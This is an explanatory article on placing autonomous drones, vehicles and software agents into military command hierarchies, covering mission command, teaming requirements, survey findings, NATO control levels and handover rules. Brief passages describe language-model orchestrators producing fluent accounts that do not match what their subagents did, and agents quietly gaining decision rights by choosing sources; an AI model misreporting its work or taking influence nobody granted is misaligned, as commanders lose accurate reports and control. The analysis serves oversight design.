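# Machines as team members and subordinates in military command hierarchies

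## What command, control and a machine subordinate are

A military command hierarchy is the arrangement of ranks and posts through which one person's decision becomes the coordinated action of thousands. Armed forces are starting to add autonomous systems to these hierarchies, including aircraft, ground vehicles, boats, and software agents that do work a headquarters staff used to do. An autonomous system here means a vehicle, weapon or program that chooses some of its own actions while carrying out a task set by a human commander. The commander treats it in some respects like a junior officer. The commander gives it a task and limits, expects reports from it, and answers to a superior for what it does.

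Much of this is still a plan. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) describes an imagined infantry company of 2028 whose squads mix soldiers with autonomous ground vehicles carrying sensors, mortars and attack drones. But the organisations are already forming. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a memo of 1 October 2026 that directs the Army to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

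### Command and control

Soldiers use "command and control", often shortened to C2, as a single phrase, but the two words name different jobs. Command is the authority to set a force's purpose and direct it, together with responsibility for the result. According to *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on how its commanders should lead, this authority comes by law with a rank or an appointment and belongs to an individual, not a headquarters. A commander may delegate parts of it but remains responsible for the result. If a captain lets a lieutenant choose the route and it turns out to be mined, the captain still answers to the colonel.

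Control is adjusting what the force does as events unfold, within the purpose that command has set. For the Army, this essentially means comparing the actual situation with the one the commander wants and deciding whether the plan must change to close the gap. Much of this is arithmetic about how fast a column can move, how much fuel it burns and how far its guns reach, and staff officers do most of it. Command relies more on judgment, and the Army holds that it "depends on actions only human beings can perform".

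*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes command from control in a way that is easier to apply to machines. In its definition, command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control modifies those conditions as the situation changes. The definition does not specify who or what does either, so an analyst can record that a program has taken over part of control without first settling whether doctrine permits it. Usage varies between countries. Australian doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), treats control as a separate kind of authority that covers part of the activities of organisations that may not normally be under the commander.

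The chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates along which orders pass down and reports pass up. In the infantry, a lieutenant leads a platoon of about thirty soldiers, a captain leads the company above it, and a lieutenant colonel leads the battalion above that. Unity of command is the rule that each subordinate answers to one commander at a time. It protects the lieutenant from contradictory orders and leaves one person to ask afterwards about what happened. When working with allies or civilian agencies makes the rule impossible to keep, the U.S. Army relies on what it calls unity of effort, cooperation towards common objectives without a common superior.

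A standard American order has five paragraphs: the situation, the mission, how to execute it, sustainment (supply and upkeep), and who is in charge and how to reach them. It assigns a task and hands over resources and some authority. Reports let the commander compare the plan with events. The Army warns that if subordinates are reluctant to pass on bad news, commanders will work from faulty assumptions and have less control, even though their orders still go out.

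### Mission command and the commander's intent

An order can prescribe every step or only the result. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers came to think that officers on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff. They and their successors developed *Auftragstaktik*, which gives a subordinate a goal, resources and a time frame and leaves the rest to him. German regulations adopted it in 1888. Its descendant, mission command, is now the declared approach of NATO and most English-speaking armies, although Hepworth and colleagues cite research showing that they practise it quite differently.

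Commanders can let subordinates improvise by giving them the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The U.S. Army advises that an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and wants soldiers two levels down to be able to remember it. Soldiers use it as a guide when the plan no longer fits, and may improvise within the bounds it sets.

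In an invented example, a lieutenant has orders to seize a bridge by six in the morning. The intent is to have the whole battalion across the river by noon, in time to block a road on the far side. When the platoon arrives, the enemy has already blown up the bridge, and the radio is dead. A scout finds an unguarded ford a mile upstream. The lieutenant moves the platoon there, secures both banks and sends a runner back to the captain. She has fulfilled the intent of her orders, though she could not carry them out as given.

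The Army calls this disciplined initiative, which means acting without being told to, in pursuit of the commander's intent and within its limits. Subordinates have a duty to exercise it. The lieutenant should follow the plan until she realises it no longer suits the situation. Then she should weigh whether the gain from acting is worth the risk of disrupting the coordination of the rest of the operation, and whether her action furthers her commander's intent. If there is time, she calls and recommends a course of action. If she cannot get through, or the opportunity would be lost, she acts and reports when she can. Had she chased some retreating trucks and left the ford unguarded, that would have been undisciplined initiative.

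The amount of freedom a subordinate is given has to change with the operation. Air assaults and river crossings by several units need close timing, so one unit's improvisation can disrupt another's schedule, while a pursuit leaves plenty of room for initiative. The German army, usually the model for mission command, needed both approaches in May 1940. During the advance through the Ardennes, some junior commanders felt too restricted by their assigned routes and departed from the movement plan, which threatened the whole column's timetable. On the second day General von Kleist warned them that offenders would face the death penalty if matters got worse. Once the fighting reached the river Meuse, the same army expected its officers to show initiative continuously. A machine built with a fixed amount of freedom would have been wrong for either the approach or the fighting that followed.

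### One drone, flown four ways

Suppose the lieutenant's platoon also has a small reconnaissance drone. In the simplest arrangement, a soldier flies it by hand while watching a screen. The soldier decides every movement, so the drone is a tool, like a pair of binoculars.

The soldier might instead mark six waypoints on a map. The autopilot flies from one to the next, holds its altitude, corrects for wind and returns home when the battery runs low, while the soldier watches and can abort the flight. This is a supervised automatic system. It follows a procedure that somebody fixed beforehand, so it keeps to its route even if it passes an enemy column.

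When the drone is flown by task, it gets an instruction such as "watch the junction north of the river and report vehicles". It then decides where to hover, when to move out of the glare, and which sightings to report. The platoon plans around the drone by posting no sentry on that road, and the drone schedules its battery change for a time when a sentry can take over. This mutual dependence makes the drone a team member, whether or not it has feelings about the platoon. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) apply a similar test in *From Tools to Teammates*, which drew on interviews with 17 serving Australian Army officers. They expect autonomous systems to become as integral to military results as the soldiers alongside them, and at that point to be team members "in a functional sense".

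When the lieutenant commands the drone by intent, she gives it orders closer to the ones she received. She tells it that the battalion has to be across by noon, that she needs warning of anything that could reach the ford before then, and that it must stay on the near side of the river. The drone checks the junction without being told to, finds it empty, detects dust on a farm track further east, moves there and reports the change. It is now a subordinate in the full sense, because the lieutenant has let it choose what to watch as well as how to watch it, within stated limits of authority, and she remains responsible for how it uses that choice.

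Task and intent differ only by degree, since even the drone at the junction had a little discretion. The labels also describe a working relationship rather than a model of aircraft, so a soldier may launch a drone by hand and have the same drone working to an intent ten minutes later.

A machine can be a team member or a subordinate without being both. A drone from the neighbouring battalion might share its pictures and adapt its path to the platoon's movements, which makes it part of the team, but it is outside the lieutenant's chain of command because it takes no orders from her. One of her own drones might respect every limit she sets and still be a poor team member because it sends forty messages an hour or hovers where the mortar crew wants to fire. A designer who checks only for obedience will miss these faults.

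Two further terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", describe how closely a person supervises a particular action. Suppose the drone can pass target coordinates to the mortars. With a human in the loop, it prepares the coordinates but sends them only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it sends them unless a supervisor stops it. If the supervisor is distracted or the radio link drops, the drone sends nothing in the first case but still sends the coordinates in the second. On-the-loop supervision therefore depends on the link, the supervisor's attention and the time available. Hepworth and colleagues similarly say that human control in general requires enough time for the operator to take in the information and decide.

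The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" apply to one function at a time. The same drone may navigate with a human on the loop and pass targets with a human in the loop. The terms also don't identify the commander. The person at the screen may be a corporal who can stop the drone but has no authority to change its purpose, so it can be unclear who commands a system even when a human is in the loop for every function.

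### Vehicles and software agents

The drone is an uncrewed vehicle, the more familiar kind of machine. Neads and colleagues distinguish military robotics, which some writers call "autonomy-in-motion", from "autonomy-at-rest", which means processes that handle information. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate autonomy-in-motion with a fictional ground vehicle. In their scenario, a soldier is badly wounded and anti-aircraft threats rule out a helicopter, so the commander orders the vehicle by voice to get the casualty to surgery, giving it priorities and limits instead of a route.

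Software agents work inside the headquarters. Richard and colleagues sketch five uses for them. In one, an agent maintains the shared picture of the area around a group of warships, querying radars, aircraft and submarine sensors when it finds gaps, and carries that picture over from one watch to the next. In another, an agent receives a campaign objective and produces options for the commander. It acts as an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents, called subagents. One subagent models supply, another models strikes and a third models intelligence collection. These uses are illustrations, but procurement has begun. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

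An agent's influence is harder to see than a vehicle's position, fuel level or failure to return. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that selects its own sources has already acquired some decision rights, because its selection determines what information the commander has to reason with. This can happen without anyone in the organisation having decided on it, and the agent's role can still look harmless on paper, where staff advise and commanders decide. The argument is based on how such agents work, not on a trial in a real headquarters, but it seems right. It means that a machine can have a great deal of influence in a hierarchy without giving or executing an order.

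### What human hierarchies rely on

The captain could leave the lieutenant alone at the river because he had reasons to expect her to act sensibly. They had the same training, she had a career and possibly her liberty to lose, and they had some confidence in each other. A machine has these things only in part or not at all, which is the central difficulty in making it a subordinate.

Shared training gives officers a common vocabulary and a similar sense of what a reasonable colleague would do. Engineers can load a machine with the vocabulary, but that sense is harder to build in, and people may imagine it is there. Hepworth and colleagues describe a hypothetical supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant around. The soldiers could easily take this for attachment and start treating the vehicle like the platoon's dog. In fact, it follows the sergeant because its reward function,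 the scoring rule that shapes its behaviour, gives too much weight to familiar data. The soldiers' usual way of predicting a comrade's behaviour would fail once the data changed.

Von Kleist plainly relied partly on fear of consequences. A milder case followed within days. General Guderian, who had repeatedly ignored von Kleist's directives, offered to resign during an argument and was surprised when von Kleist accepted. Developers can penalise a behaviour in training and a commander can ground a drone, but a court martial cannot punish either kind of machine, so people have to bear the penalties.

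Trust is the hardest to replace. The U.S. Army wants it to run both ways. Commanders delegate more to subordinates whose judgment they have seen, and subordinates take more initiative when they believe the commander will back them after an honest mistake. Mark McCallum's 2019 essay for The Forge, an Australian defence website, *Autonomous Systems, Auftragstaktik, and Governance*, points out that trust between people and machines runs only from the human to the machine. He doubts that soldiers whose lives or legal liability are at stake will prefer confidence in code to the bonds they form with people who share the consequences. He proposes copying military aviation by requiring qualifications for machines and regularly retesting those that keep learning. He also sees a gap in the aviation model, because engineers govern the aircraft and operators govern the aircrew, but a machine that learns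 falls under both. Someone would therefore need new authority to approve its training data.

A more limited kind of trust, which requires no personal history, suits machines better. The Army accepts that when units come together in a hurry, they may have only a common approach to operations to rely on, and that commanders must then assume a basic level of competence. But an unfamiliar platoon still comes from the same schools and falls under the same military law. With an unfamiliar machine, the commander has mainly the test results, and Richard and colleagues caution that these support a claim about the machine in the field only as far as the test conditions match the ones it will meet there.

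## Checking whether a machine behaves as a team member

A commander can use a test result only if somebody has decided beforehand which behaviour counts as a pass. This is hard to decide for a team member because most descriptions of good teamwork, such as "clear roles" or "effective communication", are too vague to build or test against. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) makes this criticism and offers a method for working out what a particular machine needs in a particular job. It draws on a list of ten challenges for machine "team players" that the psychologist Gary Klein published in 2004 with David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich.

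### The Basic Compact and the ten challenges

Klein and his co-authors started from what people do when they work together. Each person has to agree to take part, act predictably, let the others influence what he does, and help maintain common ground. Common ground is the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let the parties understand each other's messages. The agreement to take part, which they call the Basic Compact, is usually unspoken. Under it, each party puts the shared goal ahead of some of its own short-term goals, repairs misunderstandings when it notices them, and tells the others before it drops out. A driver rushing someone to hospital gives this kind of notice when he flashes his hazard lights to warn other drivers that they can no longer count on him to follow the usual rules.

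People lose common ground even with good equipment. During an Army exercise that the group observed, a critical event appeared on the headquarters' large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure. Everyone could see the display, but the commander could not plan on the staff member knowing about the event until he had checked.

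The ten challenges apply these ideas to machines. Suppose the lieutenant's platoon is securing the ford. She has posted no sentry on the road to the east because the platoon's reconnaissance drone is watching it.

The first challenge is entering into a Basic Compact, which requires the drone to take on its role and give notice when it can no longer fill it. If the drone flew home with a low battery and alerted only its operator, the squad nearest the road would not know that the road was unwatched.

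Two challenges concern prediction. The drone needs an adequate model of its teammates' intentions and progress. If the squad on the far bank is ten minutes late, for example, the drone should stay where it is instead of moving on as originally scheduled. Its teammates must also be able to predict what the drone will do, or the mortar crew cannot safely fire across the river. Klein's group saw a trade-off between adaptability and predictability, because a machine that adapts more readily to its operators may be harder for them to predict, and they may be less willing to adapt to it.

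Three more are about signals. The drone must reveal its status and intentions, for instance by reporting that it is leaving the road for the farm track, and why. Highly automated flight systems had already sometimes left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing and what it would do next. The drone must also interpret other people's signals. If the radio operator stops acknowledging routine messages, the platoon may be under fire. And it must help manage attention by putting a report of approaching trucks ahead of the tenth report of an empty road. An alarm with a fixed threshold rarely achieves this, because it tends to go off too early or too late. An autopilot can correct for ice on a wing without any outward sign until it can barely correct any further, and then hand a surprised crew an aircraft that is hard to fly.

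The drone also has to take direction. Klein's group suggested policies, which are explicit limits that people can change without rewriting the machine's code. The lieutenant could use one to bar the drone from crossing the river for the next hour. Goal negotiation goes further by requiring the drone to point out conflicts. If she tells it to watch both the road and the farm track and it can manage only one, it should report this and let her choose. A related challenge is collaborative planning, in which both sides treat the plan as provisional. If a sergeant moves the crossing two hundred metres upstream, he and the drone should be able to change the affected part of the plan without starting again.

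The last challenge is to limit the time and attention this coordination takes. If a soldier has to answer the drone's requests every minute, the platoon has the use of the drone's camera but can no longer use that soldier as a rifleman.

In 2004 Klein's group thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They thought a machine might at best join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking things literally and anticipating poorly.

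### Coactive design

The ten challenges describe a good machine teammate in general, but a designer with a limited budget also needs to know which of them matter for a particular job. Johnson and colleagues identify these by looking for interdependence, the relationships people and machines rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are "hard", such as the drone's need for someone else to change its battery. Others are "soft", meaning that the work could be done without help but would go better with it. The drone might classify a blurred shape as a vehicle by itself, but a sentry who glances at the picture could tell it that the shape is a tractor. In Johnson and colleagues' experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

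Coactive design boils the demands of teamwork down to three requirements, each of which runs in both directions:

- Observability: the machine makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the team, task and surroundings, visible to others, and it can observe and interpret their signals.
- Predictability: others can reasonably rely on its actions when they plan their own, and it takes their likely actions into account.
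- Directability: others can influence what it does, and it can influence what they do.

Johnson and colleagues count suggestions and warnings as direction, so a subordinate can direct its commander. For example, a drone that reports mines on the track will stop a platoon without having any authority over it. Johnson and colleagues fit most of the ten challenges under the three headings, and say that the collaborative approach runs through the whole method. They do not deal directly with the resources that coordination uses, which is a serious omission for a military user because radio bandwidth and soldiers' attention are both scarce.

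The designer uses a table to break a task into steps, list what each step requires, and rate by colour who could perform it and who could support the performer. For a performer, green means able to do the step alone, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means able only with help, and red means unable. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot, built for a 2001 thesis, that could steer around obstacles but could not reliably judge whether it could drive through them. A person could help with that judgment, provided that the person can see the obstacle (observability), the answer changes the robot's route (directability), and the robot asks before it goes ahead (predictability). The robot's designer met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question. A tester can check each requirement separately.

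Some later users turn the colours into numbers. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) gives green three points, yellow two, orange one and red none, and adds up the points for each team member. The total is useful but can mislead, so a reviewer should look at the colours first. For example, a drone with two greens and a red scores six, the same as a drone with three yellows, although the first drone cannot do part of the job.

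The best evidence for coactive design comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a link with at least half a second of delay, and had it cross rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. Twenty-six teams qualified, and Johnson's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39.

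The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. The attempts kept failing because the robot could not check its own grasp and the playback gave the operator no chance to check it. They then ran the script one step at a time and showed the next movement on the screen. This made the robot observable and predictable, but an operator who saw a mistake coming could still only abort and write a new script. So they let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. In the competition's five hose runs, the robot ran fifty scripts, half of them without intervention, and the operator made about seven corrections per run. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

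They also learned to keep direct control of single joints as a crude fallback. The operator used an on-screen virtual arm for 99% of arm commands, but the team would have failed in three of the five runs without the fallback.

This does not prove that the method won the competition, because the team also put a lot of work into its walking software and is reporting on its own entry. The operator had only one robot to look after and a working link, while a platoon in contact with the enemy may have more robots and no working link. But the hose script shows why a tester should check the three requirements separately, since the robot satisfied two of them and was still unusable.

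Nobody has a general figure for how much of each is enough. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey of the field, lists this as an open research question whose answer may vary by task. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide just enough information, because too much can be as bad as too little.

### What people with military experience ask for

Klein and Johnson derived their requirements from research on coordination, but people who have served in headquarters may want different things. Sonalysts, an American firm that develops training software, was planning a simulated setting for experiments on teams of people and AI. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) asked thirteen of the firm's staff with military backgrounds and command-and-control experience what the setting should contain, and twelve answered. In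 a second report under the same title, McCarthy and colleagues put similar questions to researchers from universities and government laboratories. Eleven took part, but only eight answered the items about autonomous teammates. Both groups rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| An autonomous teammate must be able to | Sonalysts staff (12) | Researchers (8) |
|---|---|---|
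| Notify teammates of progress and changes of state | 4.67 | 4.38 |
| Accept guidance as conditions and priorities change | 4.50 | 4.25 |
| Monitor and report its own status accurately | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| Acknowledge inputs from teammates | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Warn teammates when they should not rely on it | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Adhere to a chain of command | 4.25 | 4.00 |

The answers fit the coordination research fairly well. Reporting progress and status is observability, and accepting guidance is directability. A machine that warns people not to use it when it is likely to fail is more predictable and helps them match their reliance to its performance. The researchers also rated maintaining and repairing common ground 4.13 on average, although one of the eight disagreed.

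The order of the items means very little. Among eight people, the difference between 4.25 and 4.00 is two points, so one researcher moving from "neither agree nor disagree" to "strongly agree" would close it. The staff had little or no experience of autonomous agents. Five used no autonomous systems, and others named things like car navigation and software that makes recommendations. They were probably describing what they would expect of a good human subordinate.

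Both groups were also answering questions about a research testbed, which can change what an answer means. All eight researchers agreed that they should be able to fill any team role with either a person or a machine. An experimenter needs this to compare the two, but the researchers' agreement does not imply that a machine could replace a soldier in the field. The staff rated a similar statement, that the roles of humans and machines should be interchangeable, at only 2.50. Eight of the twelve disagreed and two agreed. One wrote that decisions which could lead to injury or death always need a human component.

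One of the twelve also disagreed that a machine must adhere to the chain of command, and one comment was that chain-of-command issues should not constrain a machine unless it is in full automatic mode. The respondent may have meant that while a person is still operating the machine, the chain of command runs through that person. That would be reasonable for a vehicle, but less so for a software agent that serves several officers at once.

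The two most relevant items can also conflict. The staff wanted a machine to accept guidance from teammates, human or otherwise, and to adhere to a chain of command. If a sergeant from the neighbouring battalion asks the platoon's drone to look behind a hill, it cannot always do both. McCarthy and colleagues did not ask which should come first, so a designer will have to settle that with the commander.

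### Whether "teammate" is the wrong word

Some researchers object to calling a machine a teammate. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that members of a successful human team share mental models, put the group's needs before their own and trust one another. They said robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self this requires, and that designers would do better to build machines that complement people rather than replace them. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, prefers to describe machines as powerful tools under human control. He worries that designers who think of a machine as a teammate will imitate human abilities and neglect the things computers do better, and that the word "teammate" blurs the responsibility of the people who build and use the machine.

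Soldiers who treat a supply vehicle like the platoon's dog may take risks to save the vehicle, and people still have to bear the blame for what it does.

People who study human-machine teams mostly use "team member" to mean a machine with certain duties in coordinating work, without claiming that it has moral status. In *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012) ask what could be more troublesome in fast-moving work than a colleague who performs well alone but cannot coordinate with anyone. They consider the term "autonomous system" misleading, because nothing is autonomous in every task and situation, and even a very simple machine can run by itself on a narrow enough task. They also cite an experiment in which students played a block-moving game with software teammates. Giving the software more autonomy did not always improve the team's performance, and sometimes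 made the software harder to follow and coordination breakdowns more frequent.

A machine can be a teammate without being anyone's equal. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes "vertical cooperation", a model from 1998 in which the higher-level agent has authority and responsibility for decisions and the lower-level agent can advise and help, a position close to that of a staff officer. The researchers who answered the second Sonalysts survey also seem to have thought that machine teammates need not be humanlike. They gave only 3.00 to the statement that human teammates must perceive a machine as cognitively similar to themselves, and 4.13 to the statement that they must perceive its skills as complementary.

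The two sides would agree on many of the tests, since a good tool also shows its status, behaves predictably and obeys its controls. They would disagree about testing whether a machine can negotiate goals and monitor how the people are doing, which nobody expects of a tool. The lieutenant does need some of this from her drone. If it cannot watch both roads, she is better off if it reports the problem than if it picks one road without alerting her. So there is good reason to keep the duties of a team member, but to use the term carefully around soldiers who may take it literally.

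### Language-model agents

The earlier work was mostly about robots and older kinds of software. Many of the agents now entering headquarters run on language models, which can take an instruction in ordinary English, reply with questions about it and restate it. That is more than Klein's group saw in the machines of 2004, few of which could make much sense of their operators' signals.

Recent writers still apply the old requirements. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), a position paper, argues that people and AI agents need common ground and coactive design. It says coactive design remains difficult to put into practice because it requires good models of the shared context, real-time coordination, and as much social and organisational work as technical work. In robotics, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors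 on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis, applies coactive design to the screens that expert operators use to write and supervise a robot's behaviour. The case for language-model agents still rests mainly on argument, and measuring them against the three requirements would provide stronger evidence.

They are likely to be stronger in some of these areas than in others. An orchestrator that prepares options for a commander should do well on directability, because a staff officer can redirect it with a sentence. Observability is harder to judge, because the orchestrator can produce a fluent account of its work that does not match what its subagents did. Predictability may be the weakest of the three, since the same request can produce a different plan on another day or after an update. Common ground can also fail inside the machine. If the officer tells the orchestrator that a bridge is down,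 the subagent planning supply routes may keep using the bridge. Somebody may have to confirm that the subagent received the information, much as the brigade commander had to call his staff member.

### A checklist for a reviewer

The exercise has to require teamwork. In a third report in the Sonalysts series, Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) rank tasks by how much the members depend on each other, which they regard as probably the most important property of a testbed. At the bottom, each member works alone and somebody adds up the results, as when three drones search three separate fields, so a drone that does well there has shown almost nothing about teamwork. Next comes work that passes in one direction, such as a drone finding a target and handing it to the mortars. Above that, work goes back and forth, as when the drone corrects the mortars' fire, and at the top all the members work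 out a problem together.

A reviewer can score a machine against the fourteen design rules in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo drew the rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after two rounds of trials with practitioners. In the second round, thirteen practitioners each judged two technologies, scoring every rule from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and writing a brief reason. The trials helped make the rules usable but did not test whether teams perform better with machines that follow them. It would help reviewers to record reasons too, because engineers can act on them more easily than on scores.

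The following checks suit a vehicle or a software agent. The reviewer should score each check separately and not average the scores, since a good average can hide an important failure.

1. Drain the battery, block a sensor or withhold a data source partway through the task. The machine should give notice before it stops, and the notice should reach everyone who relies on it.
2. Pause at random moments and ask the people working with the machine what it is doing and what it will do next. Compare their answers with its log.
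3. Change the priority halfway through. The machine should acknowledge the change, act on it and pass it on to any subagents.
4. Have someone outside its chain of command give it a conflicting instruction. It should keep to its orders and report the conflict.
5. Give it two tasks that it cannot do at the same time. It should point this out and ask which comes first, unless its orders already settle the matter.
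6. Delay or move a human teammate without telling the machine. It should notice the change and adjust, or ask.
7. Put it in conditions where earlier tests showed poor performance. It should warn people not to rely on it there.
8. Count its messages, the number that anyone used, and the minutes people spent looking after it.
9. Take away its usual interface. Someone should still be able to stop it or take over the task.

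## Placing the machine in the chain of command

The order that gives a platoon's lieutenant a drone should name the drone's commander, state who else may task it and for what, and specify how authority over it passes from one person to another. Listing the drone as the lieutenant's equipment is not enough, because the captain may want its pictures, the mortar crew may want to point its camera, and a sergeant may have to take it over if the lieutenant is hit. A tester can check whether the drone follows its orders only after someone has decided whose orders count.

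### Commanding, borrowing and receiving

Armies already have terms for how much authority a commander has over a borrowed unit, and these suit machines fairly well. In American usage, a commander with operational control of a unit may organise and employ it as the mission requires. Tactical control is narrower and lets the commander direct the unit's movements for a particular task. A unit in direct support answers requests from the unit it supports but stays under its own commander.

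Suppose the battalion owns a larger drone and puts it in direct support of the captain's company until noon. The captain can ask for a look at the ford and will normally get it, but the battalion can still refuse or call the drone away. If the battalion gives him tactical control instead, he can send the drone over the river himself. He still cannot replace its camera with a radio relay, because that would be reorganising the drone, which tactical control does not allow.

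A machine is usually best placed under the most junior commander whose task requires it most of the time. A lieutenant at a ford, for example, knows what is happening there and can redirect a drone in seconds. The argument for placing a machine higher is scarcity, since a battalion with nine platoons and only two large drones has to move the drones between platoons.

Other people only receive the drone's data. They have no right to task it, but they may depend on it as heavily as its commander does, so the order should list them too. Otherwise nobody will know whom to warn when the drone leaves.

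### NATO's five levels of control

STANAG 4586 is NATO's formal scheme for sharing uncrewed aircraft. It standardizes the interfaces between aircraft and control stations. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* says the standard was ratified in 2002 and is meant to let member countries use their own aircraft and ground stations in joint operations. It defines five levels of interoperability. In FAS's *Interoperability Levels*, each level from the third up adds to the one below. The examples in the table are invented.

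| Level | What the receiving unit can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the aircraft's data indirectly | The captain sees pictures that battalion headquarters forwards |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft | A squad leader watches the live video on a tablet |
| 3 | Also control the payload, the equipment the aircraft carries | A mortar observer turns and zooms the camera |
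| 4 | Also control the flight, except launch and recovery | The platoon's operator moves the aircraft over the ford |
| 5 | Also launch and recover it | The battalion's crew flies it from take-off to landing |

A unit can use the levels to specify how much control of an aircraft it is lending. For example, the order "Level 3 to the mortar observer from six until eight" gives the observer control of the camera while someone else controls the flight path. If the aircraft also carries weapons, the order should state which payload the observer controls.

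The levels describe what a station can do but not what its user is allowed to do. According to EverySpec's *STANAG 4586*, levels 3 to 5 assume that someone outside the unit responsible for the aircraft will operate it or its payload. But the standard does not define the concept of operations, meaning the plan for who does what, or how skilled the operators must be. A station might be able to fly an allied drone that its crew has no permission to fly. Conversely, a captain who has tactical control but no suitable station can exercise his authority by radioing the operator.

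Level 3 also gives two people control of different parts of one aircraft. If the mortar observer is following a truck when the pilot banks away from a power line, the observer loses sight of the truck. The pilot's decision should take priority when safety is at stake, but the observer needs a warning, or he may go on correcting fire from a picture he is about to lose.

The levels also leave out a distinction between ways of controlling an autonomous system. "Control of the flight" covers steering a drone with a joystick, typing "watch the junction", and changing the rule that keeps the drone on the near side of the river. These actions require quite different authority. A loan of an autonomous drone should therefore state separately whether the borrower may steer it, give it a new task, or change its limits.

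### Passing it from one controller to another

When two pilots in a cockpit exchange control, one offers it aloud, the other accepts, and the first confirms. Handing over a drone requires much the same exchange, but with more information, because the new controller, unlike the second pilot, has not been aboard the aircraft.

The battalion's operator would first give the platoon's operator the drone's position, battery state, current task and limits, along with any promises already made to other units. The platoon's operator would check that her station has a working link, then accept. The drone would then switch to her station and send both operators a message naming her as the controller. The battalion's operator would keep control until that message arrives, so that a failed handover doesn't leave the drone with nobody in control.

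The limits should stay in force after the handover. If the battalion has barred the drone from crossing the river, perhaps because the battalion's own guns are firing there, the lieutenant should not be able to lift the restriction just because she now controls the flight.

An officer who takes over a software agent can inherit instructions he has never heard. Richard and colleagues list memory that persists between operators as one of the properties that make such agents hard to test. Suppose the night watch tells an agent to ignore small fishing boats because they are cluttering the display. In the morning, a new officer sees an empty bay on the display, though fishing boats may be there. The agent should show him its standing instructions at the start of his watch and have him confirm or cancel each one.

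### When the commander is killed, or two superiors disagree

Hepworth and colleagues list the death of a team leader among the events that can disrupt a command structure in which soldiers control robots. Human units prepare for this by naming successors in advance. If the lieutenant is killed, the platoon sergeant takes over, and the soldiers nearby can see why.

The drone detects only that it has lost the lieutenant's radio signal. She may be dead, her radio may be jammed, or she may be behind a hill. If the drone treats her as dead and starts taking orders from the sergeant when she is still alive, both of them may end up commanding it. So the machine should not work out the succession itself. Its orders should contain a list of successors, and a person on the list should have to declare that he has taken over. The drone then announces the change to everyone on the list, including the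 lieutenant, who can correct it if she is alive.

Engineers who run one database on several computers have a similar problem when the computer in charge stops responding and another replaces it. One solution is to number each change of leadership and have the computers ignore any instruction with an old number. In the platoon, the lieutenant's orders might carry the number 4. When the sergeant takes over, his orders would carry the number 5, and the drone would stop acting on orders numbered 4 and tell the sender why.

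This works for one drone in radio contact, but a ground vehicle on the far bank may have missed the announcement and still be following number 4. The sergeant needs to see which machines have acknowledged him before he includes them in his plans. The numbers show only which order is newer, so the machine needs a separate check that the sender is authorised.

Superiors can also disagree while both are alive and in contact. The colonel might see the drone's video and order it east, bypassing the captain and the lieutenant. A human subordinate would usually tell him what the drone was already doing, obey if he insisted, and inform her own superior. A machine should likewise report the conflict to both superiors and obey the more senior one if he confirms the order, provided he is in its chain of command and the order is within its limits. The lieutenant has to know immediately because she has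 no sentry on the road the drone is leaving.

An equally senior officer from the neighbouring battalion has no such claim. Whatever he asks for should go to the lieutenant as a request, however urgent it sounds. If the battalions expect many of these requests, they can agree on a priority list beforehand to save her the interruptions.

### Three arrangements in 2026

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. In June 2026 the US Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build the first of them. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether these aircraft will follow only a pilot's tactical commands or take orders from command centres such as a combined air operations centre. CSIS wants a concept of mission command that varies with the type of mission.

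Uncrewed jets could sensibly, it seems, answer to either a fighter pilot or a battle manager, an officer who directs aircraft from a radar plane or a ground station, because the two have different weaknesses. The pilot is close by, faces the same threats and can use a short-range link, but is also flying a fighter and may be shot down. The battle manager has a wider view and more attention to spare, but relies on a longer link that an enemy will try to jam. A mission could use both. The battle manager would command the uncrewed jets on the way out, hand them to the pilot near the fight, and take them back if the pilot turned for home or died.

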